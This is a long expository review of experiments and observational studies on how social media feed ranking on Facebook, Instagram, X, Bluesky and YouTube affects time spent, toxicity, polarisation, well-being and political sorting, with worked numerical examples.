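*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* describes a trial that Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran with Meta around the 2020 American presidential election. They recruited 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users through invitations at the top of people's feeds. For three months from 24 September, a randomly chosen group had a chronological feed, while the rest kept the usual ranking.

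Participants spent about a fifth less time on the platform with a chronological feed than with a ranked one. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average American user, while those with a chronological feed spent 37% more (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). The fall was 35% when the Indian platform switched to random posts.

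Some of that time went to other apps. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that people with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok (about two extra hours over the three months) and 20% more on YouTube (about six). The fall in use may therefore overstate what people lost, as on the Indian platform.

The table shows how the Facebook feed changed. Like-minded sources are friends, Pages and groups whose politics match the user's, whatever they post about.

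| Share of the Facebook feed | Ranked | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Content from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Content from sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% |

On Instagram, political and untrustworthy content also rose, by 5% and 22%, but uncivil content did not fall.

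A chronological feed is also biased, because it gives the most space to whoever posts most often. An expert quoted in Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* notes that it includes every post from every group a person has joined, with no penalty for "hyper-active attention seekers". This may explain why Facebook users saw more politics and more untrustworthy content without ranking, and it gives them a good reason to use the feed less.

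Meta also changed the ranked feed during the trial, making 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the untrustworthy share of the news people viewed fell by about 24% over this period. If the changes had that effect throughout the trial, then without them the ranked feed would have contained about 3.4% untrustworthy content, and the gap between the two feeds would have been 1.0 percentage points instead of 1.8. This calculation is rough, because the two studies define untrustworthy sources differently and the shift began on 3 November, almost halfway through the trial. But it shows that the comparison depends on which version of the algorithm a company is running.

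The chronological feed did not detectably change people's political knowledge, their views on issues or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other. Its effects might partly have cancelled out, since people saw fewer insults but more politics.

### Switching ranking on and off on X

Turning ranking on and turning it off do not necessarily have opposite effects. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so Gauthier and colleagues could test both changes without the company's help. They paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters of them had been using the ranked feed, which was the default. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

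| Outcome | Chronological users moved to ranking | Ranked users moved to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of turning ranking on are statistically significant, while none of the effects of turning it off are. The shift in opinion was modest and came mainly from Republicans and independents. For example, 25% of people moved to the ranked feed called the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

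X's ranking promoted conservative posts, which made up 17% of the ranked feed and 15% of the chronological one. The ranked feed also had more posts by political activists (27% against 22%) and far fewer by news organisations (11% against 27%).

People who lost the ranked feed did not become less conservative, although one would expect them to. The sample for this comparison was about three times as large, so it would probably have revealed an effect of similar size. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow explain the difference.

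Suppose Maya follows 40 accounts on X that each post once a day. The ranked feed shows her a post by an activist she has never heard of, and she follows him. He posts ten times a day, so when she switches to the chronological feed, he supplies 10 of the 50 posts available to her each day. A user who had never tried the ranked feed would probably not have come across him.

People whom the trial switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one followed more conservative activists, while those switched the other way kept following the same accounts. Gauthier and colleagues also checked what people's chronological feeds would contain after the trial. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people switched to the ranked feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological one.

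The two groups may also have responded differently because their members differed. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, could still contribute to the difference.

People still follow the same accounts after ranking is switched off, which makes it harder to measure what ranking is worth to them. If an algorithm has already led them to accounts they enjoy, those accounts improve the chronological feed too, so comparing the two feeds understates the value of ranking. But if many of the accounts post constantly, they fill the chronological feed and make ranking look more valuable than it would to someone starting afresh. The Facebook trial has the same problem, because its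 participants had built up their friends, Pages and groups under ranking.

### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

Turning ranking off changes many things about a feed at once. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the ranking but moved posts from like-minded sources lower in the feed. Facebook's classifier predicted whether each user, friend, Page and group leaned liberal or conservative. The trial ran over the same three months as the chronological feed trial and cut exposure to like-minded sources by about a third.

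The change had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports that people also spent about as much time on Facebook as before.

The result for time spent suggests that a company could show people much less from their own side without driving them away, but it doesn't show that they have no preference for agreement. The trial demoted everything from like-minded sources, so if Maya had taken part, a like-minded friend's wedding photographs could have dropped down her feed along with the column attacking the tax. The posts that replaced them came mainly from politically neutral sources, so Maya would have seen less that agreed with her but not much more that contradicted her.

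In another part of the Meta project, researchers removed every reshared post from some people's Facebook feeds. This cut political news by more than half but reduced time on the platform by only about 5%. Participants knew less about the news afterwards, but their polarisation did not change significantly. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* reports a trial that cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70%, with no measurable effect on a range of outcomes.

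Meta's involvement calls for some caution about all these trials. The academics had the final say over what they published, and the company could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to assess it, judged the studies rigorous and carefully checked but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

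### Hiding toxic posts

Researchers can change a feed without a company's permission by asking people to install a browser extension, a small program that edits web pages before they appear. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did this with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension hid any post, comment or reply that a classifier predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic. It hid 7% of what the treated group would have seen and cut average toxicity by 73%.

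People used the platforms less, with time on Facebook falling by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and they saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mostly social media such as Reddit. Their posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. In Kalra's model, where the feed has a weight of 0.16, a 73% cut in exposure would make what people share about 19% less toxic. The two trials therefore agree fairly well that the feed has a modest influence, although Kalra's covered posts that people forwarded and this one covered posts they wrote.

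Judged by their behaviour, users were worse off when toxic posts were hidden, but someone may dislike an insulting post and still be unable to resist reading the replies. To test this, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran an online survey in which they showed 4,120 people posts and varied how many of the posts were toxic. They recorded who opened the comments, then asked how much people would have to be paid to read similar posts in a later task.

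People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. They seemed to want a higher payment to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, which suggests that reading it made them worse off, though the evidence is weak. Swearing made no difference to the payment they wanted, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining than a cleaner version. A feed that learned from these clicks would promote both hateful posts and posts with swearing, even though people apparently disliked the hateful ones.

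In a second experiment, reported in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts from some of 664 Facebook, X and Reddit users for six weeks and measured anxiety and depression with standard medical questionnaires. Filtering worsened symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.05 to 0.25). Anxiety rose by 0.7 points out of 21 and depression by 1.0 out of 27. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12 percentage points.

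The researchers put the cost at about $158 per person over the treatment period. They estimated how much the extra symptoms reduced people's quality of life and valued the loss at each person's income. For example, if someone earning $70,000 a year loses 2% of their quality of life for six weeks, the cost is 0.02 × (6 / 52) × $70,000 = $162. The participants did not provide this valuation and might have given a very different one.

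The researchers' main explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations in the filtered group. Symptoms worsened more among people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users, as opposed to large accounts. A reader can still learn from a friend's rude post what people she knows are arguing about. Among the removed toxic political posts that the classifier could assign to a side, most came from the user's own side, so some of what people lost may have been like-minded content.

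In the trial's second control group, the extension hid an equal share of non-toxic posts at random. This group's mental health did not change, so gaps in the feed cannot explain the harm. Symptoms were still higher twelve weeks after the trial began, and people in the filtered group were no more likely than others to report that their social media experience had changed.

Even so, the result needs replication. The sample was small, and the explanation relies partly on comparisons between still smaller groups. The effect is also larger than the improvements in well-being of 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations that the researchers cite from studies in which people left Facebook altogether. Both findings could be true if Facebook harms people in other ways, such as by encouraging envy, while the arguments on it make them feel less alone. But filtering out a small part of the feed would then lower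 well-being by more than leaving Facebook raises it.

### Promoting different posts

A platform can re-rank posts instead of hiding them. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to re-rank political posts on X for ten days. The researchers looked for eight kinds of hostile content, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to compromise. Moving these posts down reduced affective polarisation by about 2 degrees on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100.

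Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so William Brady and colleagues could write their own algorithms for their trial. They gave each of 2,000 American users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One was chronological, one ranked posts by predicted engagement, and one limited the influence of extreme users who post a great deal. According to Northwestern University, the third feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear, whereas Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes it as reducing the reach of extreme users without evaluating content.

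The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. It also led people to think others in their network were more hostile to the opposing party, but they did not post, like or share significantly more. After the election, people with the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based one.

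This is good evidence that a feed can be calmer without being less enjoyable, but the gain in enjoyment might not carry over to other platforms. Bluesky's users lean left, and many may have been especially tired of political anger after that election. The researchers also built the engagement-based feed themselves to imitate commercial ranking, so it could have been worse at finding posts people like than Meta's or X's feeds, which draw on far more data.

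Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the feeds that companies actually supply. Their extension altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking, and each of the others had one of five alternatives:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
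- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a liberal taking a conservative position.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value.
- **Add News** inserted articles on topics that interested the user, from 95 reliable outlets of varied slant.

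Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, which would reverse about two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The result is only just significant at the 5% level, and with ten main outcomes one false positive would be unsurprising. But it is consistent with the fall of about 2 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found.

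This result need not conflict with the earlier null results either. The X trial's estimate for partisanship and polarisation has a margin of error of 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.027. Switching to a chronological feed also brings in more politics and more untrustworthy content, whereas four of the five new rankings were designed specifically to reduce polarisation, and the fifth added news from reliable outlets.

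Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. If X's algorithm already maximised the time people spent there, no outsider's ranking should have increased it. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford quotes Stray as saying that the team doesn't know why it rose. Stafford guesses that X had become so infuriating that people stayed longer when the feed gave them some relief. X may also have been optimising for something other than time on a desktop computer, such as replies or advertising revenue.

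People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index that covers good and bad experiences and meaningful connections. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings accounted for most of this, lowering the index by 0.068 and 0.064. Both added posts from accounts the user did not follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that these may have displaced posts people valued, or that people may have disliked bad news and challenges to their preconceptions. The second explanation would fit a preference for content that agrees with the reader, but the trial can't distinguish between the two. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation by 0.042 without a significant fall in the index.

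The trial found no effect on general well-being across the five rankings combined. This is some evidence that calmer feeds don't cause large psychological harm, but only one of the five directly demoted toxic posts, and people could still find those posts further down. Hiding a friend's angry post completely might have a different effect from showing it later.

### Users' welfare and political effects

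Many of these trials were designed to measure political effects, which are a poor guide to whether users are better off. Suppose a new ranking makes Tom dislike Maya's party less. Calmer politics may benefit other people, which is an externality, but Tom may not care, and he may even miss feeling solidarity with his own side. Similarly, the trial that found a conservative shift on X did not test whether the people whose opinions changed became better informed, so it does not show whether they gained or lost.

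In the X trial, neither turning ranking on nor turning it off had a significant effect on life satisfaction. Moving to the ranked feed increased people's use of X, but the results are consistent with anything from a very small improvement in their life satisfaction to a decline of about 0.1 standard deviations.

Life satisfaction may be too broad a measure to detect the value of a feed. A person who enjoys her evening scroll a little more may still rate her life as a whole the same. Questions about how much people enjoy the platform are more sensitive, but they can miss harms that people don't connect with their feed. In the filtering trial, the people whose anxiety rose did not seem to notice any change in their social media.

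The direct measures also give conflicting results on toxic posts. Bluesky users enjoyed a less toxic feed more, and survey respondents seemed to want extra payment to read a hateful post, but people in the filtering trial became lonelier and more anxious. This may be partly because the posts came from different people. Readers probably lose little when a stranger's abuse is removed, but hiding a friend's outburst can cut them off from a conversation. If so, a platform could demote toxic posts from large accounts and leave those from friends alone, which is close to what Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues recommend.

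None of the trials measured how users would value a feed that stopped supplying like-minded political articles but was otherwise unchanged. The closest is the trial that demoted like-minded sources. Its finding on time spent is weak evidence that such articles matter little to the typical user, which would be unsurprising because political content of every kind makes up less than a seventh of the Facebook feed. An average effect near zero could still hide losses for people who care much more about politics than the average user.

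### When everyone's feed changes

In each of these trials, only a tiny fraction of a platform's users had a new feed. Facebook participants with a chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had chosen to share from ranked feeds. If Meta turned ranking off for everyone, those friends would share different posts.

The fall in toxic writing gives a rough idea of how such effects build up. Suppose a filter cuts the toxicity people see to 27% of its former level, and each person's own posts become 28% less toxic as a result, about the average for Facebook and Twitter. If everyone had the filter, the posts entering it would also be 28% less toxic, so people would see only 0.27 × 0.72 = 19% of the original toxicity. They would then write slightly milder posts, and so on. If people keep responding in the same proportion, their posts end up about 35% less toxic, so imitation would increase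 the filter's effect on what people write by about a quarter. The true figure could be smaller, because a small group of extreme users writes much of the toxic content, and they may be harder to influence than volunteers for an experiment.

Professional creators had as little reason to adapt in these trials as on the Indian platform, but they could respond more strongly if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. A politician who gets attention on X by insulting opponents, for example, might stop. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation by more than their trial did. They also argue that six months was long enough for users to adjust, since this generally takes about three months, but the trial could not show how long creators would take.

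The harms that trials find could also shrink when everyone's feed changes. If Maya alone has a toxicity filter, her friends can discuss an argument she never saw, but if her friends have one too, fewer people will join the argument and she will have less to miss. The loneliness in the filtering trial might therefore have arisen partly because few people had a filter.

The participants were unusual as well. Only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation to the Meta trial on reshared posts agreed to take part, and participants in the chronological trial were much heavier users than average. Researchers can give under-represented groups more weight, but volunteers may still differ in ways that the weights don't capture. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, 17,095 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. People left the groups at similar rates,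 so the comparison between them is probably fair, but it describes people who were willing to keep the extension.

The extensions also worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants could still have seen their usual feeds on their phones, so the trials probably understate the effects of changing people's feeds on all their devices.

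## How much political sorting comes from users and how much from ranking

Trials that change a feed's ranking show how people respond to the change, but they show less about why an ordinary feed leans towards a user's politics. Maya's feed could be full of anti-tax posts because her friends share them, because she follows anti-tax pages, or because the ranking places them above other posts. The lean is at least some evidence of what she wants if it comes mostly from her own choices, but weaker evidence if the ranking adds most of it.

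Gentzkow and Shapiro asked a similar question about newspapers in *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010). They measured slant in more than 400 daily newspapers by counting phrases that one party in Congress used more than the other, such as "death tax" for Republicans and "estate tax" for Democrats. Right-leaning papers sold better in Republican areas, which let them estimate the slant that would earn each paper the most. From this they concluded that reader tastes account for about 20% of the variation in slant. But a feed can be tailored to each user, while a newspaper can match only the average taste of its market.

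### The isolation index

Researchers often measure how far left and right read different things with the isolation index, which they borrowed from studies of racial segregation. They first work out what share of each site's readers are conservative, leaving out moderates. A person's conservative exposure is the average of these shares across the sites that person visits. Then

isolation = average exposure of conservatives − average exposure of liberals.

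The index is 0 if both groups read the same sites and 1 if they never share one. Suppose ten conservatives and ten liberals each read one of two sites:

| Site | Conservative readers | Liberal readers | Conservative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 0.2 |

The conservatives' average exposure is (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.68, and the liberals' is 0.32, so isolation is 0.36. If the sites' audiences split 6 to 4 instead, isolation falls to 0.04, so isolation can be low even when each site's audience leans noticeably to one side.

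Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, estimated an index of 0.075 for American online news in 2009, equivalent to audiences splitting about 64 to 36 in the two-site example. The average conservative's exposure was 60.6%, like that of someone who read only *USA Today*'s site, and the average liberal's was 53.1%, like that of someone who read only CNN's. Online news was more segregated than local newspapers (0.041) but less segregated than national ones (0.104). Neighbourhoods (0.187) and circles of trusted friends (0.303) were far more segregated.

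Most online news reading went to a few large, fairly centrist sites. Readers of small partisan sites also read widely. For example, visitors to the left-wing site ThinkProgress were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited Fox News.

### Newer estimates for news sites and Facebook

The 2009 figure predates the shift to reading news through personalised feeds. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) used a browser extension to record what American Facebook users read in 2018. Isolation across all the news sites they visited was 0.22 on a version of the index that gives heavy readers more weight, compared with 0.07 to 0.08 in the earlier data. Differences in samples and methods probably explain some of this rise, because Levy found no substantial change in segregation between 2007–08 and 2017–18 in a panel that covered both periods.

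Levy also separated visits by how people reached the site. On the standard index, isolation was 0.14 for visits that did not come through Facebook, 0.18 for visits through friends' posts, and 0.43 for visits through posts by pages, the public accounts of outlets and other organisations. The higher figure for pages may partly reflect users' own sorting, since they choose which pages to follow, but the ranking also decides which of those pages' posts they see.

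A more basic weakness of the isolation index is that it measures whether two groups visit different places, not whether they read differently slanted news. If a left-leaning and a right-leaning site publish the same news agency report, its readers on the two sites count as separated even though they read the same text. An index based on whole sites also misses sorting between articles from the same outlet, and this second error is probably the more serious one on social media.

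In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) scored the slant of each article from its text. They trained a language model on about 3,000 articles that experts had rated, and combined its scores with Facebook's records of views, clicks and shares in 2019. Their polarisation index is the difference between the average slant of the articles Republicans and Democrats click on, scaled to run from −1 to 1. The index was 0.16, which corresponds to 89% of the difference in slant between the average *New York Times* article and the average Fox News article. When the researchers gave every article its outlet's average slant instead, the index fell to 0.10. Older estimates based on whole outlets may therefore miss a good deal of the sorting on Facebook.

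### From available posts to clicks

Researchers look for the source of political sorting by comparing the posts a user's friends and pages have shared, the posts that appear in the feed, and the posts the user clicks on. If the posts in the feed lean more toward the user's politics than the posts shared, that suggests ranking contributes to sorting, and if the posts clicked on lean further still, that suggests the user's choices do too.

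Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who worked for Facebook, compared the effects of ranking and users' choices in *Exposure to Ideologically Diverse News and Opinion on Facebook* (2015), using about 10 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. Ranking made people less likely to see opposing articles than like-minded ones, by 5% for conservatives and 8% for liberals. People were then less likely to click on the opposing articles they saw than on the like-minded ones, by 17% for conservatives and 6% for liberals. Facebook's summary, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015), described the feed as only "slightly more aligned" with a user's own ideology. The figures support that description, but for liberals the ranking removed slightly more opposing news than their own clicking did.

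The largest drop in political news from the other side came before ranking, in what users' friends shared. Such news made up 24% of the political news shared by liberals' friends and 35% of that shared by conservatives' friends. If people had instead drawn articles at random from everything on Facebook, the figures would have been around 45% and 40%.

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues repeated the exercise for the 2020 election with Meta's data, adding posts from pages and groups. They found that conservatives and liberals saw largely different political news, and that posts by pages and in groups had more segregated audiences than friends' posts. According to Michigan Public (2023), more political links reached only conservatives than reached only liberals, and conservatives engaged with the political news in their feeds more often.

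Whether ranking contributed to the separation depends on how the researchers counted links. Segregation was higher among the posts users were shown than among the posts available to them when links were grouped by website, but not when each link was treated separately. Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, argues that treating links separately is the better method, because a site such as YouTube hosts material from both political extremes.

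Grouping links by website can mislead. Suppose half the available posts on each side link to that side's newspaper and half to YouTube videos that favour that side. The two sides share no links, so isolation by link is 1. Isolation by website is only 0.5, because YouTube's audience looks evenly mixed. If the ranking drops every YouTube post, perhaps because the videos load slowly, isolation by website rises to 1, although the two sides were already seeing different material.

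Messing co-wrote the 2015 study and used to work at Facebook, so is not a neutral judge, but González-Bailón and colleagues also warn against relying on websites. On average, ranking did not change segregation, but it slightly increased it for links that users and pages posted and reduced it for links in groups. Messing adds that in the chronological feed trial, ranking reduced exposure to political content from like-minded sources, even though it increased the share of all content from them. The additional like-minded posts must have been largely non-political.

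Braghieri and colleagues used the chain to estimate how much sorting occurred before anyone clicked. The articles shown in people's feeds account for 83% of the polarisation index, or about 0.13 of the 0.16, and clicks account for the remaining 0.03. If feeds had simply reflected what friends shared, polarisation in the articles shown would have been at least 60% of its actual level, or about 0.08. Everything else that shapes a feed, including followed pages, groups and ranking, therefore accounts for at most about 0.05. On these figures, ranking could directly account for up to about a third of the sorting. Its indirect share could be larger, because friends can share only articles they have come across, often in their own ranked feeds.

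People can sort themselves almost as much without a feed. In separate browsing records, Braghieri and colleagues found that news reading was only slightly more polarised in sessions that began on social media than in those that began on an outlet's homepage. Homepage visitors sorted themselves almost entirely by choosing different outlets, whereas social media users also read differently slanted articles from the same outlets. The homepage visitors may have been more partisan to begin with, so this comparison does not show what feed users would read without their feeds.

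Search engines seem to produce less sorting than Facebook. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, report that news reached through Facebook is about 2.5 times as polarised as news reached through search. For *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (2023), Ronald Robertson and colleagues used a browser extension during the 2018 and 2020 elections to record the Google results participants saw, the results they clicked on and the other sites they visited. Participants' politics had only a small and inconsistent relationship with the results they saw, a more consistent one with the results they clicked on, and the most consistent one with their browsing as a whole.

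This suggests that users did most of the sorting. But search results partly reflect the terms people type, so someone looking for a particular newspaper will see it whether or not Google personalises anything.

### Why records cannot settle the division

All these comparisons treat the stages as separate, but clicks and follows train the ranking, which influences what people click on and follow next.

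Suppose Maya clicks on 12% of the posts she sees from her own side and 10% of those from the other. Her feed starts evenly split, and each week the platform sets each side's share of the feed to that side's share of her clicks the week before. In the first week, 55% of her clicks go to her own side. After ten updates, her own side supplies 86% of the feed and receives 88% of her clicks.

A researcher who saw only the final week would attribute 36 points of the lean to the feed and two to Maya. But the feed would have stayed evenly split if she had no preference, and her clicks would have stayed at 55% if the platform had not updated the feed. The lean needs both causes, so no percentage split between them is uniquely correct. A real feed would probably shift less, because platforms use many other signals and have a limited number of posts of each kind.

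Ranking can also change whom users follow over time. In the X trial, the ranked feed led people to follow more conservative activists. A study that took those follows as given would attribute them to the users' own choices, even though the ranking had prompted them. The 2015 and 2020 Facebook studies start from the user's existing network, which Messing notes was built partly through Facebook's suggestions of friends, pages and groups.

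### Breaking the loop on YouTube and Facebook

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) separates the effect of users' choices from that of YouTube's recommendations. The study used programs that first watched the same videos as a real user. One then continued with the videos the user had actually watched, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. On average, the programs that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing, and the difference was largest for histories with a lot of partisan content. The heaviest partisan viewers were therefore choosing more partisan videos than the algorithm would have given them.

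Unlike a program, a person has political tastes and might always pick the most partisan of ten recommendations. In *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, first circulated in 2022, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues used real people's YouTube accounts but told participants which recommendation to click on by its position in the list. The recommendations therefore still reflected YouTube's data on each person, including past choices recorded in the account's history, but not the person's own choices during the test. They grew somewhat narrower and leaned mildly towards the user's politics, but seldom led to extreme content.

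*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people chose what to watch while the researchers controlled the recommendations. The site resembled YouTube and offered either balanced or slanted selections of real videos. The selections had little effect on people's policy views but did change what they watched, so recommendations can influence viewing even when users are free to choose. Each person had one short session, so the experiments don't test the effects of a system that learns from someone for months.

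Researchers can also study changes that a company makes to its ranking, since no individual user's clicks determine when they happen. Shaw, of the London School of Economics, uses Facebook's update of January 2018, which gave priority to reshared posts from people socially and politically closer to the user. The weakness is that everyone's feed changed at once, so researchers have to separate the effects of the update from those of other news at the time.

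### Following the other side's news

Levy invited people at random to follow certain news outlets, so that differences in follows between groups would not reflect differences in taste. In February and March 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users completed a survey. At the end, one group saw buttons to follow up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, another saw buttons for up to four conservative outlets, such as Fox News, and a control group saw none. Nobody was paid to follow an outlet, and Facebook's ranking treated the new follows like any others.

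In Levy's experiment, 59% of people offered outlets from their own side followed at least one, compared with 48% of those offered outlets from the other side. Levy tracked the feeds and browsing of a smaller group with a browser extension. Over two weeks, the offers added 64 posts from like-minded outlets to people's feeds but only 31 from opposing ones.

Part of this gap arose because people followed fewer opposing outlets. To separate the causes, Levy wrote the number of posts a user sees from an outlet as

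E = S × A × U,

where S is whether the user follows the outlet, A is the outlet's share of the posts in the feed if so, and U is the total number of posts the user sees. Invented averages close to the real results show how the calculation works:

| | Opposing outlets | Like-minded outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets followed (S) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Share of the feed per outlet (A) | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Posts seen in total (U) | 2,000 | 2,200 |
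| Posts seen from the outlets (E) | 30 | 66 |

The gap is 36 posts. If only one factor changed, raising the number of opposing outlets followed to 2 would add 10 posts, raising their share of the feed to 1.5% would add 15, and raising total use would add 3. The remaining 8 appear only when two or more of these factors change together so, as in Maya's loop, they can't be attributed to a single cause.

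Of the three factors in Levy's data, the algorithm contributed the most to the gap, 39.7% according to Levy's (2024) slides on the same experiment. Facebook therefore showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets even after they had chosen to follow those outlets. This is better evidence of an effect of ranking than the observational chain, because the experiment randomly assigned the outlets people were offered.

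In the control group, the posts in people's feeds were no more like-minded than the outlets they followed, so observational data alone would not have shown that the algorithm holds back posts from opposing outlets. Levy suggests that people who follow an opposing outlet without a researcher's invitation are unusually interested in it, so the algorithm holds back fewer of its posts. These people were also less ideologically extreme than those who followed outlets from their own side.

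Still, the 39.7% attributed to the algorithm partly reflects users' own behaviour. The algorithm's effect grew slightly over time, as one would expect if it was learning from how people responded to the new posts. Levy found no sign that the ranking picked an outlet's more liberal articles for liberals and its more conservative ones for conservatives. The sorting within outlets that Braghieri and colleagues measured a year later may therefore come mostly from what friends share.

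People read the opposing posts that reached them. The offers raised visits to the opposing outlets' websites by 79%, from 1.7 visits in two weeks, and to the like-minded outlets' websites by 21%, from 13.2. People were as likely to click on links from newly followed outlets as on links from other news outlets at the same position in the feed. But people offered opposing outlets used Facebook somewhat less, a result significant only at the 10% level. If this effect is real, a company that wants people to stay has a commercial reason to hold such posts back, even from people willing to read them.

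Users' follows also depended more on prompts than is apparent from the records. At most 0.5% of the control group followed one of the corresponding liberal or conservative outlets during the next two weeks, while around half of those who saw the buttons did so immediately. Facebook makes similar suggestions all the time, and Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman note that the ranking then uses the pages people follow as signals. If Facebook mostly suggests pages from a user's own side, it can add to political sorting without changing how it orders posts.

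## What users say about personalisation and the posts it selects

Even a complete record of what Maya follows, sees and clicks would not show whether she is glad afterwards that she saw the posts, so behaviour alone can mislead even a company that wants to please its users. Researchers and platforms therefore also ask users which posts they want.

### Impulsive and reflective choices

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may refill it, thinking the guest loves crisps, while the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

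In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's preferences count as the user's real ones. The user looks at posts one at a time. Each post has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive self. If it does, she moves on to the next one without thinking. If not, her reflective self decides whether to stop. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post there is a probability q that it still wants more. With each post she also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time.

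A visit therefore has two phases. While she still wants to be there, she views 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. Once she has had enough, her impulsive self keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each of these costs her W and gives her nothing. Adding the phases together gives

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

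The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and does so only if it expects to gain.

Suppose v = 2 and W = 1 for Maya. The table shows her average visit with an invented feed and with two changes to it.

| Feed | p | q | Posts she wants | Extra posts on impulse | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.900 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
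| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.900 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.50 | 0.923 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 12 |

Both changes lengthen her visits from 11 posts to 14, but one lowers her welfare by a third and the other raises it by a third. A company that sees only session lengths can't tell them apart, so it could make the wrong change even if it cared nothing for profit.

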